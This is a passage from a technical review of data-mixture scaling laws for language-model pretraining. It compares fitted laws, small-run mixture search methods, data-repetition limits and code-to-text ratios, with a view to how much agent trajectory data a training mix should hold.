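The researchers tested the fitted laws on models with 3 billion parameters, trained on four mixtures, and on one 7-billion-parameter run. These are the average relative errors for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Target | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
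| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

Shukor and colleagues continued with the additive law for their language models on the grounds that it had the lowest errors. It did on five of the seven targets, but its error on Wikipedia was so large that the average over all seven slightly favours the joint law, at 1.30% against 1.39%. On GitHub, the target closest to agent data, the joint law's error was twice the additive law's. The joint law fit the small runs better on every target, but this was guaranteed because the additive law is a special case of it.

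These errors measure how far the predicted loss is from the actual loss, but choosing a mixture depends on the differences in loss between mixtures. A law that predicts a loss 2% too low for every mixture still finds the best one, while a law that is 0.3% too low for some mixtures and 0.3% too high for others may not, because the loss can change very little near the optimum. Five large runs are too few to show whether the law ranks mixtures correctly at scale.

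In a separate set of runs on the Pile, another public corpus, about 10 mixtures were enough to fit a scaling law for four domains, and about 20 for six or eight. An experiment with image and text data in three domains also needed about 10. So a proper fit for agent data, code and text might take only a couple more mixtures than the Hephaestus team trained, provided they were spread over the triangle of possible mixtures.

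### Four models with 7 billion parameters

The more practical test is whether a calculated mixture produces a better model. Shukor and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. One used natural proportions, with each domain's share matching its size in SlimPajama, and another gave all seven domains equal shares. The other two used shares calculated with the additive law, one to minimize the average loss over the seven domains and the other to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use for alignment. They expected low loss on OpenHermes to go with good benchmark scores.

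| Mixture | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to OpenHermes | 37 | 67 | 72 | 40 |
| Tuned to the seven-domain average | 32 | 60 | 72 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 46 | 70 | 40 |
| Natural proportions | 25 | 51 | 71 | 43 |

The differences are large on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and small elsewhere. On MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, the model trained on natural proportions did no better than guessing. Natural proportions were best on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Each mixture was run only once, so gaps of one or two points mean little, but the 12-point gap on MMLU is unlikely to be due to chance.

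Equal shares scored five points higher than natural proportions on MMLU but five points lower on BoolQ. Both calculated mixtures beat equal shares on both tests. Equal shares look like a tolerable default for a developer who hasn't taken any measurements.

In the mixture tuned to the seven-domain average, the calculated shares ranged from 8% for GitHub to 25% for C4, even though that target weights every domain equally. Valuing several domains equally is therefore not a reason to train on them equally. Under the fitted laws for four domains of the Pile, the best training mixture matched the target weights only when the target was a single domain.

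An equal split also depends on how you divide the corpus into domains. C4 and Common Crawl are both web pages, so an equal split over seven domains gives web text 29%. If you merge the two, web text gets 17%. The same problem applies to agent data, code and text. If you count retrieved web pages and trajectories as separate domains, equal thirds become equal quarters and half of the corpus is agent data.

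The researchers also corrected the OpenHermes mixture by hand, raising Wikipedia's share from the zero calculated with the law to 1%. If the 10% minimum also applied to the seven-domain grid, four of the seven calculated shares were lower than any in the runs used to fit the law, and a law is least reliable when it extrapolates beyond its data.

The experiment provides limited evidence about agents, because neither SlimPajama nor the Pile has an agent domain. All the models started from random parameters, as the small Hephaestus models did. The laws also assume an endless supply of fresh text in every domain. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) drops that assumption, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) treats model size differently. Low loss is useful only if it goes with success at agent tasks, which is a separate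 question.

### The exponential law and BiMix

Other groups have proposed different formulas, and the choice of formula partly decides what the best mixture can look like.

The exponential law comes from Ye et al. (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. For a given model size and number of tokens, it reads:

L = c + k·exp(t₁·h₁ + … + t_n·h_n)

The constant c is a floor on the loss, and k sets the size of the part that depends on the mixture. Each t gives the effect of one domain, and a more negative t means the domain lowers the loss faster. The exponential increases with the sum inside it, so for a single target (and positive k) the predicted optimum is to use only the domain with the most negative t. The law predicts a mixture only when the developer adds up the losses on several targets that favour different domains. The additive law can predict a mixture for a single target if the γs are below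 1.

Ye et al. used their law to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model and trained it on 100 billion tokens. The model performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture. They also applied the law to continual training, where it predicted the share at which a model starts to forget what it knew, so their law is closer to the Hephaestus setting than the Apple laws are. However, the method takes a lot of compute. According to *Chameleon* (2025), which describes a rival method that trains a single small model, the exponential law uses four model sizes and 20 mixtures, and Chameleon needs two orders of magnitude less compute. A model trained on Chameleon's mixture had lower loss on books and web pages and slightly higher loss on arXiv papers and GitHub code.

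Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, proposed a law with two variables, a domain's own share h and the number of training steps s:

L = (A/h^α)·(B/s^β + C)

The bracket describes how the loss falls as training goes on, with C as its floor. The factor in front raises or lowers that whole curve depending on the domain's share. Each domain needs only five constants, so the total grows in proportion to the number of domains, whereas the exponential and additive laws need constants for the effect of every domain on every other.

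Ge and colleagues report an average error below 0.2%, but on an easy test. They trained on a mixture for 200,000 steps and used the earlier losses to predict the last one for the same mixture. In a harder test, they predicted losses for mixtures they had left out of the fit. These predictions were still good on average, but noticeably weaker in the worst domain of the Pile.

The bigger objection to BiMix is that its prediction of agent loss ignores how the rest of the mixture is divided. If the agent share stays at 30% and the developer moves 20 points from text to code, BiMix predicts the same agent loss, so it can't represent any benefit that code might have for agents. Shukor and colleagues compared BiMix with the additive law on 200-million-parameter models and found average errors on GitHub of 2.26% for BiMix and 0.26% for the additive law.

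### RegMix and RegMix-D

The survey by Chen and colleagues separates explicit methods, which fit a readable formula, from implicit ones, which train a general-purpose predictor. The best-known implicit method is *RegMix*, for which Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each. They trained each model on 1 billion tokens, using a different random mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. They then trained a predictor made of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about each domain's share, to estimate the loss on web text. The predictor scores a million candidate mixtures in seconds, and they averaged the hundred best to get the final mixture.

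Training all 512 models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. To check the predictions, the researchers trained 64 of these larger models on new mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 97%, compared with 88% for plain linear regression. A model trained on the mixture RegMix chose performed better than all 64. Using more models with shorter runs also improved the predictions, with 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each giving better results than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

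RegMix assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at every model size and training length, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. The additive law also implies rank invariance, and the Hephaestus ratio depends on it. The 97% correlation across a thousandfold increase in model size is the best direct evidence for it, but web text was the only target and the largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

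The methods so far all fix one mixture for the whole run, but *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets it change. RegMix uses only the final loss of each small model, while RegMix-D also uses the losses recorded during training. Its predictor takes the current step, mixture and loss, and estimates the loss at the next checkpoint. At five points in training, the developer picks the mixture that the predictor estimates will lower the loss most by the next point. The developer can choose these mixtures before training starts, or during training using the large model's actual losses.

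In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average score on 13 tasks was 44.8 with human-chosen proportions, 47.4 with RegMix and 48.4 with the version of RegMix-D that adapts during training. RegMix-D still reached 48.2 with a quarter of the small models. Changing the mixture during training therefore added about one point, compared with the 2.6 points gained by switching from human judgement to RegMix. This modest gain is relevant to agents because adding a mid-training stage also changes the mixture late in the run. Zhao and colleagues optimised for web text alone and did not compare RegMix-D with other dynamic methods.

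### Why the laws work

These formulas began as curves fitted to data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives one from assumptions about learning. It treats each domain as a long list of skills, ordered from common to rare. Domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, and each has its own rare ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its loss the most. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills reduce the loss more, so they displace rare skills from other domains, such as Wikipedia. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition.

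If that were all, the best training mixture would be the same as the target weights, and a developer who cared equally about three domains should train on equal thirds. Experiments contradict this, so the theory needs a second effect. A model also has to see enough examples of a skill that it has room for, and some domains need more examples than others. The resulting formula for domain i is:

L_i = c_i·x_i^(−b_i) + A_i·(D·h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

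Here x_i, the number of skills that domain i gets in the competition, depends on the shares of all the domains, and D·h_i is the number of tokens from domain i. The second term shifts the best mixture away from the target weights, towards domains that are harder to learn.

On this theory, equal thirds are right if the developer values agent skill, coding and general text equally and the three are equally hard to learn. Either condition could fail, which would change the best mixture. Tool documentation may be about as hard to learn as the rest of the corpus, but long trajectories full of unpredictable tool responses probably are not.

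Dai and Zheng compared their formula with competing ones on the 64 larger models from the RegMix experiment. They fitted each formula to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the others.

| Law | Relative error | Absolute error | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and noise | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |
| Competition only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Additive | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
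| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 0.136 | 289 |
| Exponential | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |

Their two-term formula has the lowest error, but the ranking of the other laws is less clear. The exponential law comes last on relative error but is close to the additive law on absolute error, which suggests that it goes wrong mainly on domains where the loss is small. The additive law is also at a disadvantage because, with 17 domains, it has to fit 35 constants per target from fewer than 64 models. The exponential law did much better in the earlier comparison by Shukor and colleagues, which used four domains and 25 mixtures for fitting. Its error on GitHub was 0.44%, against 0.19% for the additive law and 1.35% for a straight-line fit. In both comparisons, the law with the lowest error was proposed by the researchers who ran the comparison. The earlier one is probably more relevant here,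 since agent data, code and text make only three domains.

Dai and Zheng also trained new models in four settings on the mixture each law predicted to be best, and the mixture from their own law gave the best result each time. In another test, they fitted their law to models with 122 million parameters and used it to predict the best mixture for a model with 1 billion. That mixture did as well as the one from the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to runs that included the 1-billion scale.

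### Where to place the small runs

The quality of a fit is limited by the mixtures used to make it, and researchers do not agree on how to choose them. *Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the design choices in existing methods as lacking justification or consensus. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced the inconsistent results of earlier methods to poorly estimated constants.

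*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) attributes poor predictions with many domains to how the mixtures for the small runs are sampled. RegMix and Olmix draw random mixtures around the natural proportions. When there are many domains, these mixtures are nearly alike, and so are the small models' losses, which leaves little to learn from. In each LinMix run, a domain is either absent or at its maximum share, which depends on how much data of that kind exists, except that at most one domain takes up the remainder. Both approaches gave good predictions with 24 domains. With 288, the random mixtures gave almost useless predictions, while LinMix's mixtures worked well even with a straight-line fit.

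A straight-line law has no dip, so its best mixture always fills the most useful domains to their maximum shares and leaves out the rest. This is acceptable with hundreds of narrow domains, but with three broad ones, the maximum shares the developer set beforehand would determine nearly all of the mixture, and the law could never predict an optimum like 36%.

Baniecki and colleagues also calculated a separate mixture for each goal. For models with 4 billion parameters and data from 40 domains, the mixture for everyday language reduced the share of code and mathematics. The coding mixture raised the share of programming languages and pages about software, and the mathematics mixture raised the share of mathematics and science. On a test of short Python programs, the model trained on their coding mixture solved 44% of the problems, compared with 30% for the model trained on natural proportions.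 On school mathematics, their mathematics mixture led to a score of 34%, compared with 21% for natural proportions and 14% for the mixture that RegMix had picked for mathematics. They trained each of these models only once, but the RegMix result suggests that a calculated mixture can do worse than natural proportions.

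## Does the best mixture change with model size and data supply?

All the methods above find a mixture in small, short runs and then apply it to a large, long one. The best mixture shifts between the two because a bigger model has more capacity to store what it learns, and a longer run may use up a scarce kind of data and have to repeat it. In the experiments so far, model size shifts the best mixture modestly, while a shortage of data can change it drastically.

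### Longer runs and diminishing returns

In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large, an older design with 774 million parameters, on the seven domains of the public RedPajama corpus. They searched for the best mixture for a run of 0.3 billion tokens and again for a run of 1.2 billion, then tried both mixtures at both lengths. The scores are perplexities, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

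| Mixture | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Tuned at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Tuned at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each mixture did best at its own training length, so the ranking changed with length. But using the wrong mixture lost only about a tenth of the gain over equal shares.

The best mixture moved because returns diminish faster in some domains than in others. Wikipedia and scientific papers made up large shares of the best mixtures for short runs, but their value fell quickly as tokens were added, while varied web text kept lowering the loss. To project the best mixture for larger budgets, Kang and colleagues assume that each domain adds a penalty of β·n^(−γ) to the loss, where n is the number of tokens from that domain. Then, if a domain's best token count grew by some factor between two budgets, it grows by the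 same factor at the next budget step.

In an invented example, the best split of 10 billion tokens is 4 billion of agent data and 6 billion of web text, and the best split of 20 billion is 7 billion and 13 billion. Doubling the budget therefore multiplies agent tokens by 1.75 and web tokens by 2.17. If the same factors apply twice more, the best splits are about 12 and 28 billion, then 21 and 61 billion. The agent share falls from 40% to 35%, 30% and then 26% as the budget grows about eightfold.

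The researchers fitted the rule on at most 0.6 billion tokens and projected it to 3 billion. The projected mixture reached an average perplexity of 21.12, compared with 21.74 for the RegMix mixture. But it would be a poor choice for a coding agent, because its perplexity on GitHub code was 7.48, the worst of any mixture they tried. Equal shares with 30% more tokens reached 5.78.

Projection also requires smooth curves, and real curves may not be smooth. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), power laws fitted to small runs for two domains, Stack Exchange and Hacker News, contradicted the losses measured at ten times the scale. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny models tend to give inaccurate results when the goal includes mathematics and code as well as simpler general skills, and attributes this to insufficient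 training.

### The capacity-aware law

AutoScale varied the length of the run and kept the model size fixed. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, by Jingwei Li, Xinran Gu and Jingzhao Zhang, is about size. It starts from the same capacity competition as Dai and Zheng's theory, with a total capacity M, and assumes that the loss on each kind of knowledge falls as a power of the capacity it gets. Solving for the best division gives the law:

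L = C + Σ Kᵢ/(ηᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ)

The sum runs over hidden kinds of knowledge, and predictions were most accurate with five kinds. ηᵢ is the amount of kind i in the mixture, calculated as a weighted sum of the real datasets' shares. The other letters are fitted constants. As in the joint law, size and mixture appear in the same term, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

How much it changes depends only on the differences between the βs. If they were all equal, M would shrink every term by the same factor and the best mixture would stay put. Take two kinds of data whose best shares are 50% each in a small model, with βs of 0.3 and 0.2 and both αs at 0.2. In a model eight times larger, the best share of the kind with the larger β drops to 46%. A kind of data whose loss keeps falling slowly with size gains share, because more of the remaining loss is there. (The derivation assumes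 that the exponents are nearly equal, which is a little awkward for a law whose main use depends on them differing.)

Li and colleagues fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The six model sizes ranged from 590 million parameters, with 12 million active, to 7 billion, with 150 million active. The researchers pre-trained each model on the usual amount of data, then mid-trained it for 20 billion tokens on one of 11 mixtures, for 66 runs in total. One mixture was a hand-made reference, and each of the others raised or lowered one domain (English, Chinese, knowledge, code or mathematics) by a fifth. All the mixtures are close to the reference, so the law should be less reliable far from it.

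They then used the law to choose mixtures for a model with 55 billion parameters and 1.2 billion active, eight times the active size of the largest model in the fit. They made the value judgement about the target explicit, as a set of weights on seven benchmarks. The balanced target puts 20% on MMLU, 15% each on reasoning puzzles, two mathematics tests and a programming test, and 10% each on a science test and a Chinese knowledge test. The specialised targets shift the weights. The mathematics target doubles the harder mathematics test to 30%, the code target raises programming to 25%, and the knowledge target raises MMLU to 30% and cuts programming to 4%. These are the weighted average scores of the 55-billion-parameter model, in percent:

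| Target | Small-model mixture, unchanged | Exponential law | Apple's laws | Capacity-aware law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics | 44.8 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Code | 49.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Knowledge | 55.1 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.5 |

A small-model mixture used unchanged on the large model scored 1.4 to 4.9 points below the capacity-aware law's mixture. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers found the small-model mixture by a different method. The small-model mixture still beat the best hand-made recipe, which came from a search on the large model and scored 49.6 on the balanced target. The capacity-aware law's lead over Apple's laws is always under a point, so accounting for size in some way seems to matter more than the exact formula.

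For the balanced target, larger models did best with a larger share of knowledge data and smaller shares of mathematics and code. None of the five domains was agent data. Tool documentation might behave like knowledge data and tool calls like code. The best share of documentation would then rise with model size and the best share of tool calls would fall, but nobody has published that measurement.

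### Counting the passes

The corpora in these experiments were large enough that supply was rarely an issue. Trajectories are different. Take a developer with a pool and a run about the size of NVIDIA's, 40 billion trajectory tokens and 500 billion tokens in all. The number of passes through the pool is:

r = h · D_total/D_target

Here h is the scarce data's share of the training mix, D_total is the length of the run and D_target is the size of the scarce-data pool. A 10% share (50 billion tokens) gives r = 1.25, and a 36% share (180 billion tokens) gives r = 4.5.

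A pilot run cannot show this, because 20 billion tokens of training at a 36% share would use only 7.2 billion tokens from the pool, with no repetition.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, by Anastasiia Sedova and colleagues at Apple, reports more than 2,000 runs on this problem, using models with 101 to 805 million parameters. The researchers limited the supply of one kind of data (German, French or Swahili text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers or high-quality web pages) and filled the rest of each run with general web text that never ran out. They found that the number of passes over the limited data determines when overfitting starts, whatever combination of pool size and share of the mixture produces that number. Overfitting means the model memorises the repeated text and its loss on new text of the same kind goes up.

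Their law converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

D_T = D_target · (1 + r₁·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. With r₁ at 5, a value chosen for illustration, the developer's 50 billion trajectory tokens at a 10% share count as 49.8 billion fresh ones, while the 180 billion at a 36% share count as 141 billion. By the end of the 36% run, each repeated token is worth about half a fresh one.

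The full law adds the generic data and predicts the loss on the scarce domain:

D_eff = (1 − h)·D_total + τ·D_T

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ·h

τ is the value of a fresh scarce token relative to a generic one. The generic tokens always count in full, which is how the law represents their second role as a regulariser, something that keeps a model from memorising its examples. Earlier work on training with a single source found that about four passes were nearly as good as fresh data, and many developers took that as a ceiling. In the mixtures, the lowest loss on the scarce domain came at up to 15 to 20 passes.

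### How pool size and budget set the best share

Leave out the γ term for a moment. Raising the scarce share then pays for as long as a repeated scarce token is worth more than a fresh generic one. On pass r it is worth τ·e^(−(r−1)/r₁) generic tokens, and that falls to exactly one when:

r = 1 + r₁·ln τ

With r₁ at 5 and τ at 2, the best number of passes is 4.5, which is a 36% share for the 40-billion-token pool and the 500-billion-token run. The match with *Hephaestus* is a coincidence of the invented constants, and it disappears when the budget changes. With the same pool and constants, the best share is 71% for a run of 250 billion tokens and 18% for a run of a trillion.

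In the experiments, the best number of passes over the scarce data rose with run length, so the best share for that data falls somewhat more slowly than in inverse proportion to run length. The researchers describe γ·h as a penalty for giving the scarce data a large share. But a positive γ would make the best number of passes fall in longer runs, so the fitted γ may well be negative.

In their results, with 50 million tokens of German available, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. The small model's share would therefore have been five times too high for the larger model. But the runs lasted about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger model also trained on about five times as many tokens, and both shares come to roughly 20 passes over the German data.

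The law extrapolates better to longer runs than to larger models. When Sedova and colleagues used the law, fitted to the first half of their runs, to set shares for the second half, the typical choice wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share in hindsight. A law that treated repeated tokens as fresh wasted 88%. For a model larger than any in the fit, the law's choices wasted 24% on mathematics, 58% on German, and at least 94% on French and Swahili, where the predicted shares fell outside the range they had tested. They leave open whether the constants hold for models with several billion parameters.

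All of these optima minimise loss on the scarce domain alone, so with unlimited German data the best share of German was 100%. As the German pool grew from 50 million to 1 billion tokens and its share rose, the smallest model's average on English benchmarks fell from 43.7% to 39.7%. For a developer who also cares about general ability, the share given by the law is closer to an upper limit than to a recommendation.

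### A wider filter, or more passes?

A developer short of good data can also accept lower-quality data. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and compared a narrow slice with broader ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, the top 1% of pages (26 million tokens) gave a loss of 2.80. The next 9% gave 2.33, because the model repeated those pages less often. When the pools were ten times larger, the broader slice no longer had an advantage over a moderately strict one.

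The retrieved web pages in *Hephaestus* are worse training data than real trajectories, but in a long training run they may still be a better use of tokens than a tenth pass through a small seed set.

The experiments with two scarce domains, Wikipedia and scientific papers, are more direct evidence on equal ratios. Giving both domains the same share worked better than giving them shares proportional to pool size when the pools were large, but worse when they were small. Setting the number of passes separately for each domain, at 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, beat the best proportional mixture. So an equal split makes most sense when no domain is scarce, but agent data usually is.

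### Small tests that repeat too little

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, showed that a short test can be badly wrong about the best mixture when one ingredient is scarce. They mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of well-edited Wikipedia articles, with web pages and measured loss on WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes through it. In a test with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best share was 100%, which is plausible because 232 million tokens of WikiText is only two passes.

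Their remedy is to shrink the data pool in proportion to the run. Training on a sixteenth of WikiText in a run a sixteenth as long keeps the number of passes the same at every share. In that test, the best share was within 10 percentage points of the true one. For the developer with 40 billion trajectory tokens, a matching pilot would use 2.5 billion of them in a run of 31 billion tokens, and a 36% share would again mean 4.5 passes.

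The shrunken test fails on very small models. A model with 30 million parameters did best with about 24 passes over the pool, and a sixteenth of the pool then held too few distinct tokens to learn from. The shrunken test missed the best mixture by 55 points, while the ordinary test missed by 25. With two scarce sources instead of one, a single shrunken test also gave the wrong mixture, though two shrunken tests of different lengths were enough for a model with 757 million parameters. Fitting a straight line to the results of ordinary tests at several lengths eventually did as well, but by the fourth length those tests had used 94% as many tokens as the final run.

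Zhou and colleagues ran most configurations once, but repeated runs differed by less than 0.01 in loss, far less than the effects they report. They measured only the scarce domains, as with the data-constraint law.

### Code with and without text

Code is much more plentiful than trajectories, and there the question is whether ordinary text helps a model learn it. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on pure code, another 117 on 70% code and 30% text, and another 117 on 30% code and 70% text. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. The researchers measured loss on a company's private code and fitted a scaling law to each set of 117. They then compared the three laws at fixed model sizes:

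| Parameters | Code tokens per parameter at which text helps |
|---|---|
| 31.6 million | 70/30 beats pure code up to almost 300; 30/70 does so only up to about 40 |
| 173 million | Almost none |
| 940 million | None |

Mixing in text helps only small models trained on little code, and two details make the benefit look even weaker. The models in the table have 31.6 and 173 million parameters, fewer than any that Luo and colleagues trained, so the clearest evidence for mixing comes from extrapolating the fitted curves to smaller sizes. The token counts also cover only code. A 30/70 model trained on 10 billion tokens of code has also trained on 23 billion tokens of text, so it has used more than three times the compute of the pure-code model. With equal compute, text would help even less.

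Part of the reason may be that code benefits from more training tokens per parameter than text does. At one fixed computing budget, a 2.3-billion-parameter model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest code loss. A 6.4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for text, did worse. The researchers suggest that code is so repetitive that a model needs a huge volume of it to encounter anything new.

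Luo and colleagues measured only code loss, so their result does not mean that a coding agent can do without text. An agent also has to read instructions and explain its actions.

### Machine-written text

Other models generate much agent data, including some of the documentation in *Hephaestus*, so the best share of synthetic text is relevant too. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary web pages with three kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rewritten in clear prose, web pages it had turned into questions and answers, and textbook chapters it had generated. To find the best shares, they trained about 400 models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters on 1 to 50 billion tokens and measured loss on a range of ordinary English text.

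| Synthetic data | Best share in small runs | Best share in larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prose | About 30% | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | About 50% | About 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Under 5% | Higher, but still below the other two |

In the same models and on the same test, the best share stayed steady with scale for one kind of data, fell for another and rose for the third. How the best share changes with scale seems to depend on the particular data.

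The 30% figure is uncertain. The search included shares of 20% and 50% but none in between, so 30% itself was not tested, and the best share could be anywhere in that gap. In a separate set of runs, mixtures with 33% and 67% rewritten prose gave similar losses. The 67% mixture was slightly better when the researchers extrapolated the trend to more tokens and slightly worse when they extrapolated it to larger models. Longer runs and larger models can therefore shift the best share in opposite directions, and a developer who scales up both may see little net change.

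The 30% figure does not support the 36% in *Hephaestus*, because rewritten web pages are still web pages and the test used ordinary text.

### When a ratio carries over

Reusing a mixture on a somewhat larger model seems to work. *MergeMix* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture that was chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model and used unchanged on a 16-billion-parameter one, where it beat a manually tuned mixture. When the difference in size is larger, it is reasonable to expect a loss of a few benchmark points, and a scaling law that includes model size can recover some of it.

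When data is plentiful, its share of the mixture can be carried over from small runs to the large one. When data is scarce, it is better to choose the number of passes first, then calculate the share from the size of the data pool and the training budget. The number of passes need not be exact. In the runs with two scarce domains, a broad range of pass counts gave results at least as good as the best mixture trained with 10% less compute. Neither approach helps if the small runs start from random parameters and the large one does not, or if the small runs measured loss on only one of the domains that matter.

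By these standards, the 36% agent share in *Hephaestus* was risky because it was applied to a model twelve times larger than those in the small runs, with no law to correct for the difference. Data supply was less of a risk. Even the largest small run would have used under 12 billion of the 103 billion agent tokens, and the first stage of the 8-billion-parameter run presumably went through them about once. Applying the same ratio to a smaller pool is risky. With 40 billion tokens of trajectories and a 2-trillion-token run, a 36% share means 18 passes over the trajectories. That is near the top of what models with under a billion parameters tolerated, and larger models overfit sooner.

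## What do code and ordinary text each contribute?

The Hephaestus experiment never varied the ratio of text to code. Other researchers have, mostly for coding models and on tasks without tools.

### Why an agent might need both

The usual argument for code starts with the similarity between tool calls and code. For example, `get_forecast(city="Lisbon", date="2026-03-04")` is valid Python, so a model that has read a lot of code already knows how to use the brackets and named arguments. Code may also teach how a definition relates to its use. A programmer defines a function in one file and calls it in another with the right arguments, and an agent does much the same with a tool it knows only from documentation. Scripts are also examples of multi-step procedures, such as fetching data, checking it, handling errors and continuing.

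The argument for including ordinary text is that an agent has to understand requests that users make in words, often vaguely. It also needs facts that function definitions don't contain, such as which airports serve London. Most agents plan in prose before they act, and source code has little prose outside its comments.

Any of these claims could be wrong. For instance, a model might learn bracket syntax from a few thousand fine-tuning examples, in which case pre-training on code for that purpose would waste tokens.

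### Lemur and the 10:1 mixture

Xu, Su and colleagues (2023), from the University of Hong Kong and Salesforce, made an early attempt to build an agent model on this reasoning. *Lemur* argued that agents need both language and code, while the open models of the time specialised in one or the other. The researchers continued pre-training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 90 billion tokens, with ten tokens of code for each token of text. Python made up 73% of the mixture. They favoured scripting languages because an agent can run a line of script immediately and see the result. They then fine-tuned the model on about 300,000 examples to produce Lemur-Chat.

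Lemur-Chat beat the other open models on 12 of 13 agent benchmarks. These are some of the scores, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for comparison:

| Task | Llama 2 70B Chat | Code Llama 34B Instruct | Lemur 70B Chat | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with Python or Wikipedia search | 20.3 | 14.9 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Database queries | 67.9 | 67.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Security puzzles in a terminal | 9.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
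| Web browsing (WebArena) | 1.7 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 21.6 | 37.3 | 59.7 | 41.8 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that a model strong in language but weak in code can manage simple tools, while a model good at code does better on tasks with many possible actions, such as browsing or moving around a house. Code Llama and Llama 2 70B fit that pattern, since Code Llama beats Llama 2 70B on the last three tasks with half as many parameters.

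But the models also differ in their fine-tuning, and that seems to explain most of Lemur's lead. On ordinary benchmarks, Lemur and Llama 2 were close before fine-tuning and far apart after it:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Python (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 56.8 | 51.2 | 30.5 |
| Lemur 70B, base | 54.9 | 51.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 48.7 | 38.9 | 31.1 |
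| Lemur 70B Chat | 66.3 | 61.9 | 61.0 |

The code-heavy pre-training had its clearest effect on a test of data-science programming, where the base model's score rose from 11.3 to 30.7. Its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 68.9 to 64.5.

The 10:1 ratio is tentative. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues explain that they tried several code-to-text ratios on Llama models "to roughly estimate" a good one and found 10:1 efficient, but they give no scores from those runs. They say they lacked the compute for a systematic study and that the ratio would need adjusting for other models, since smaller ones are more likely to lose language knowledge.

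### The Qwen2.5-Coder ratio test

A year later Alibaba's Qwen team did publish scores. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, compared three mixtures of code, text and mathematics for a coding model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | 100 : 0 : 0 | 85 : 10 : 5 | 70 : 20 : 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common coding tests | 49.8 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 40.3 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
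| MATH | 10.3 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 56.8 | 62.9 |
| C-Eval | 35.9 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| HellaSwag | 58.3 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Average | 37.3 | 48.9 | 55.0 |

(The original table has two apparent misprints. It gives the pure-code average as 31.3, although the seven scores average 37.3, and it lists the middle mixture as 85, 15 and 5, which adds up to 105.)

The 70:20:10 mixture had the best average, and the team used it for 5.2 trillion tokens of training. Hui and colleagues suggest that text and mathematics help with coding once their share passes some threshold. The two coding tests hardly support this, because pure code scored highest on both. Scores fell at 85% code and rose again at 70%, but with only three mixtures, this could reflect a threshold or variation between runs.

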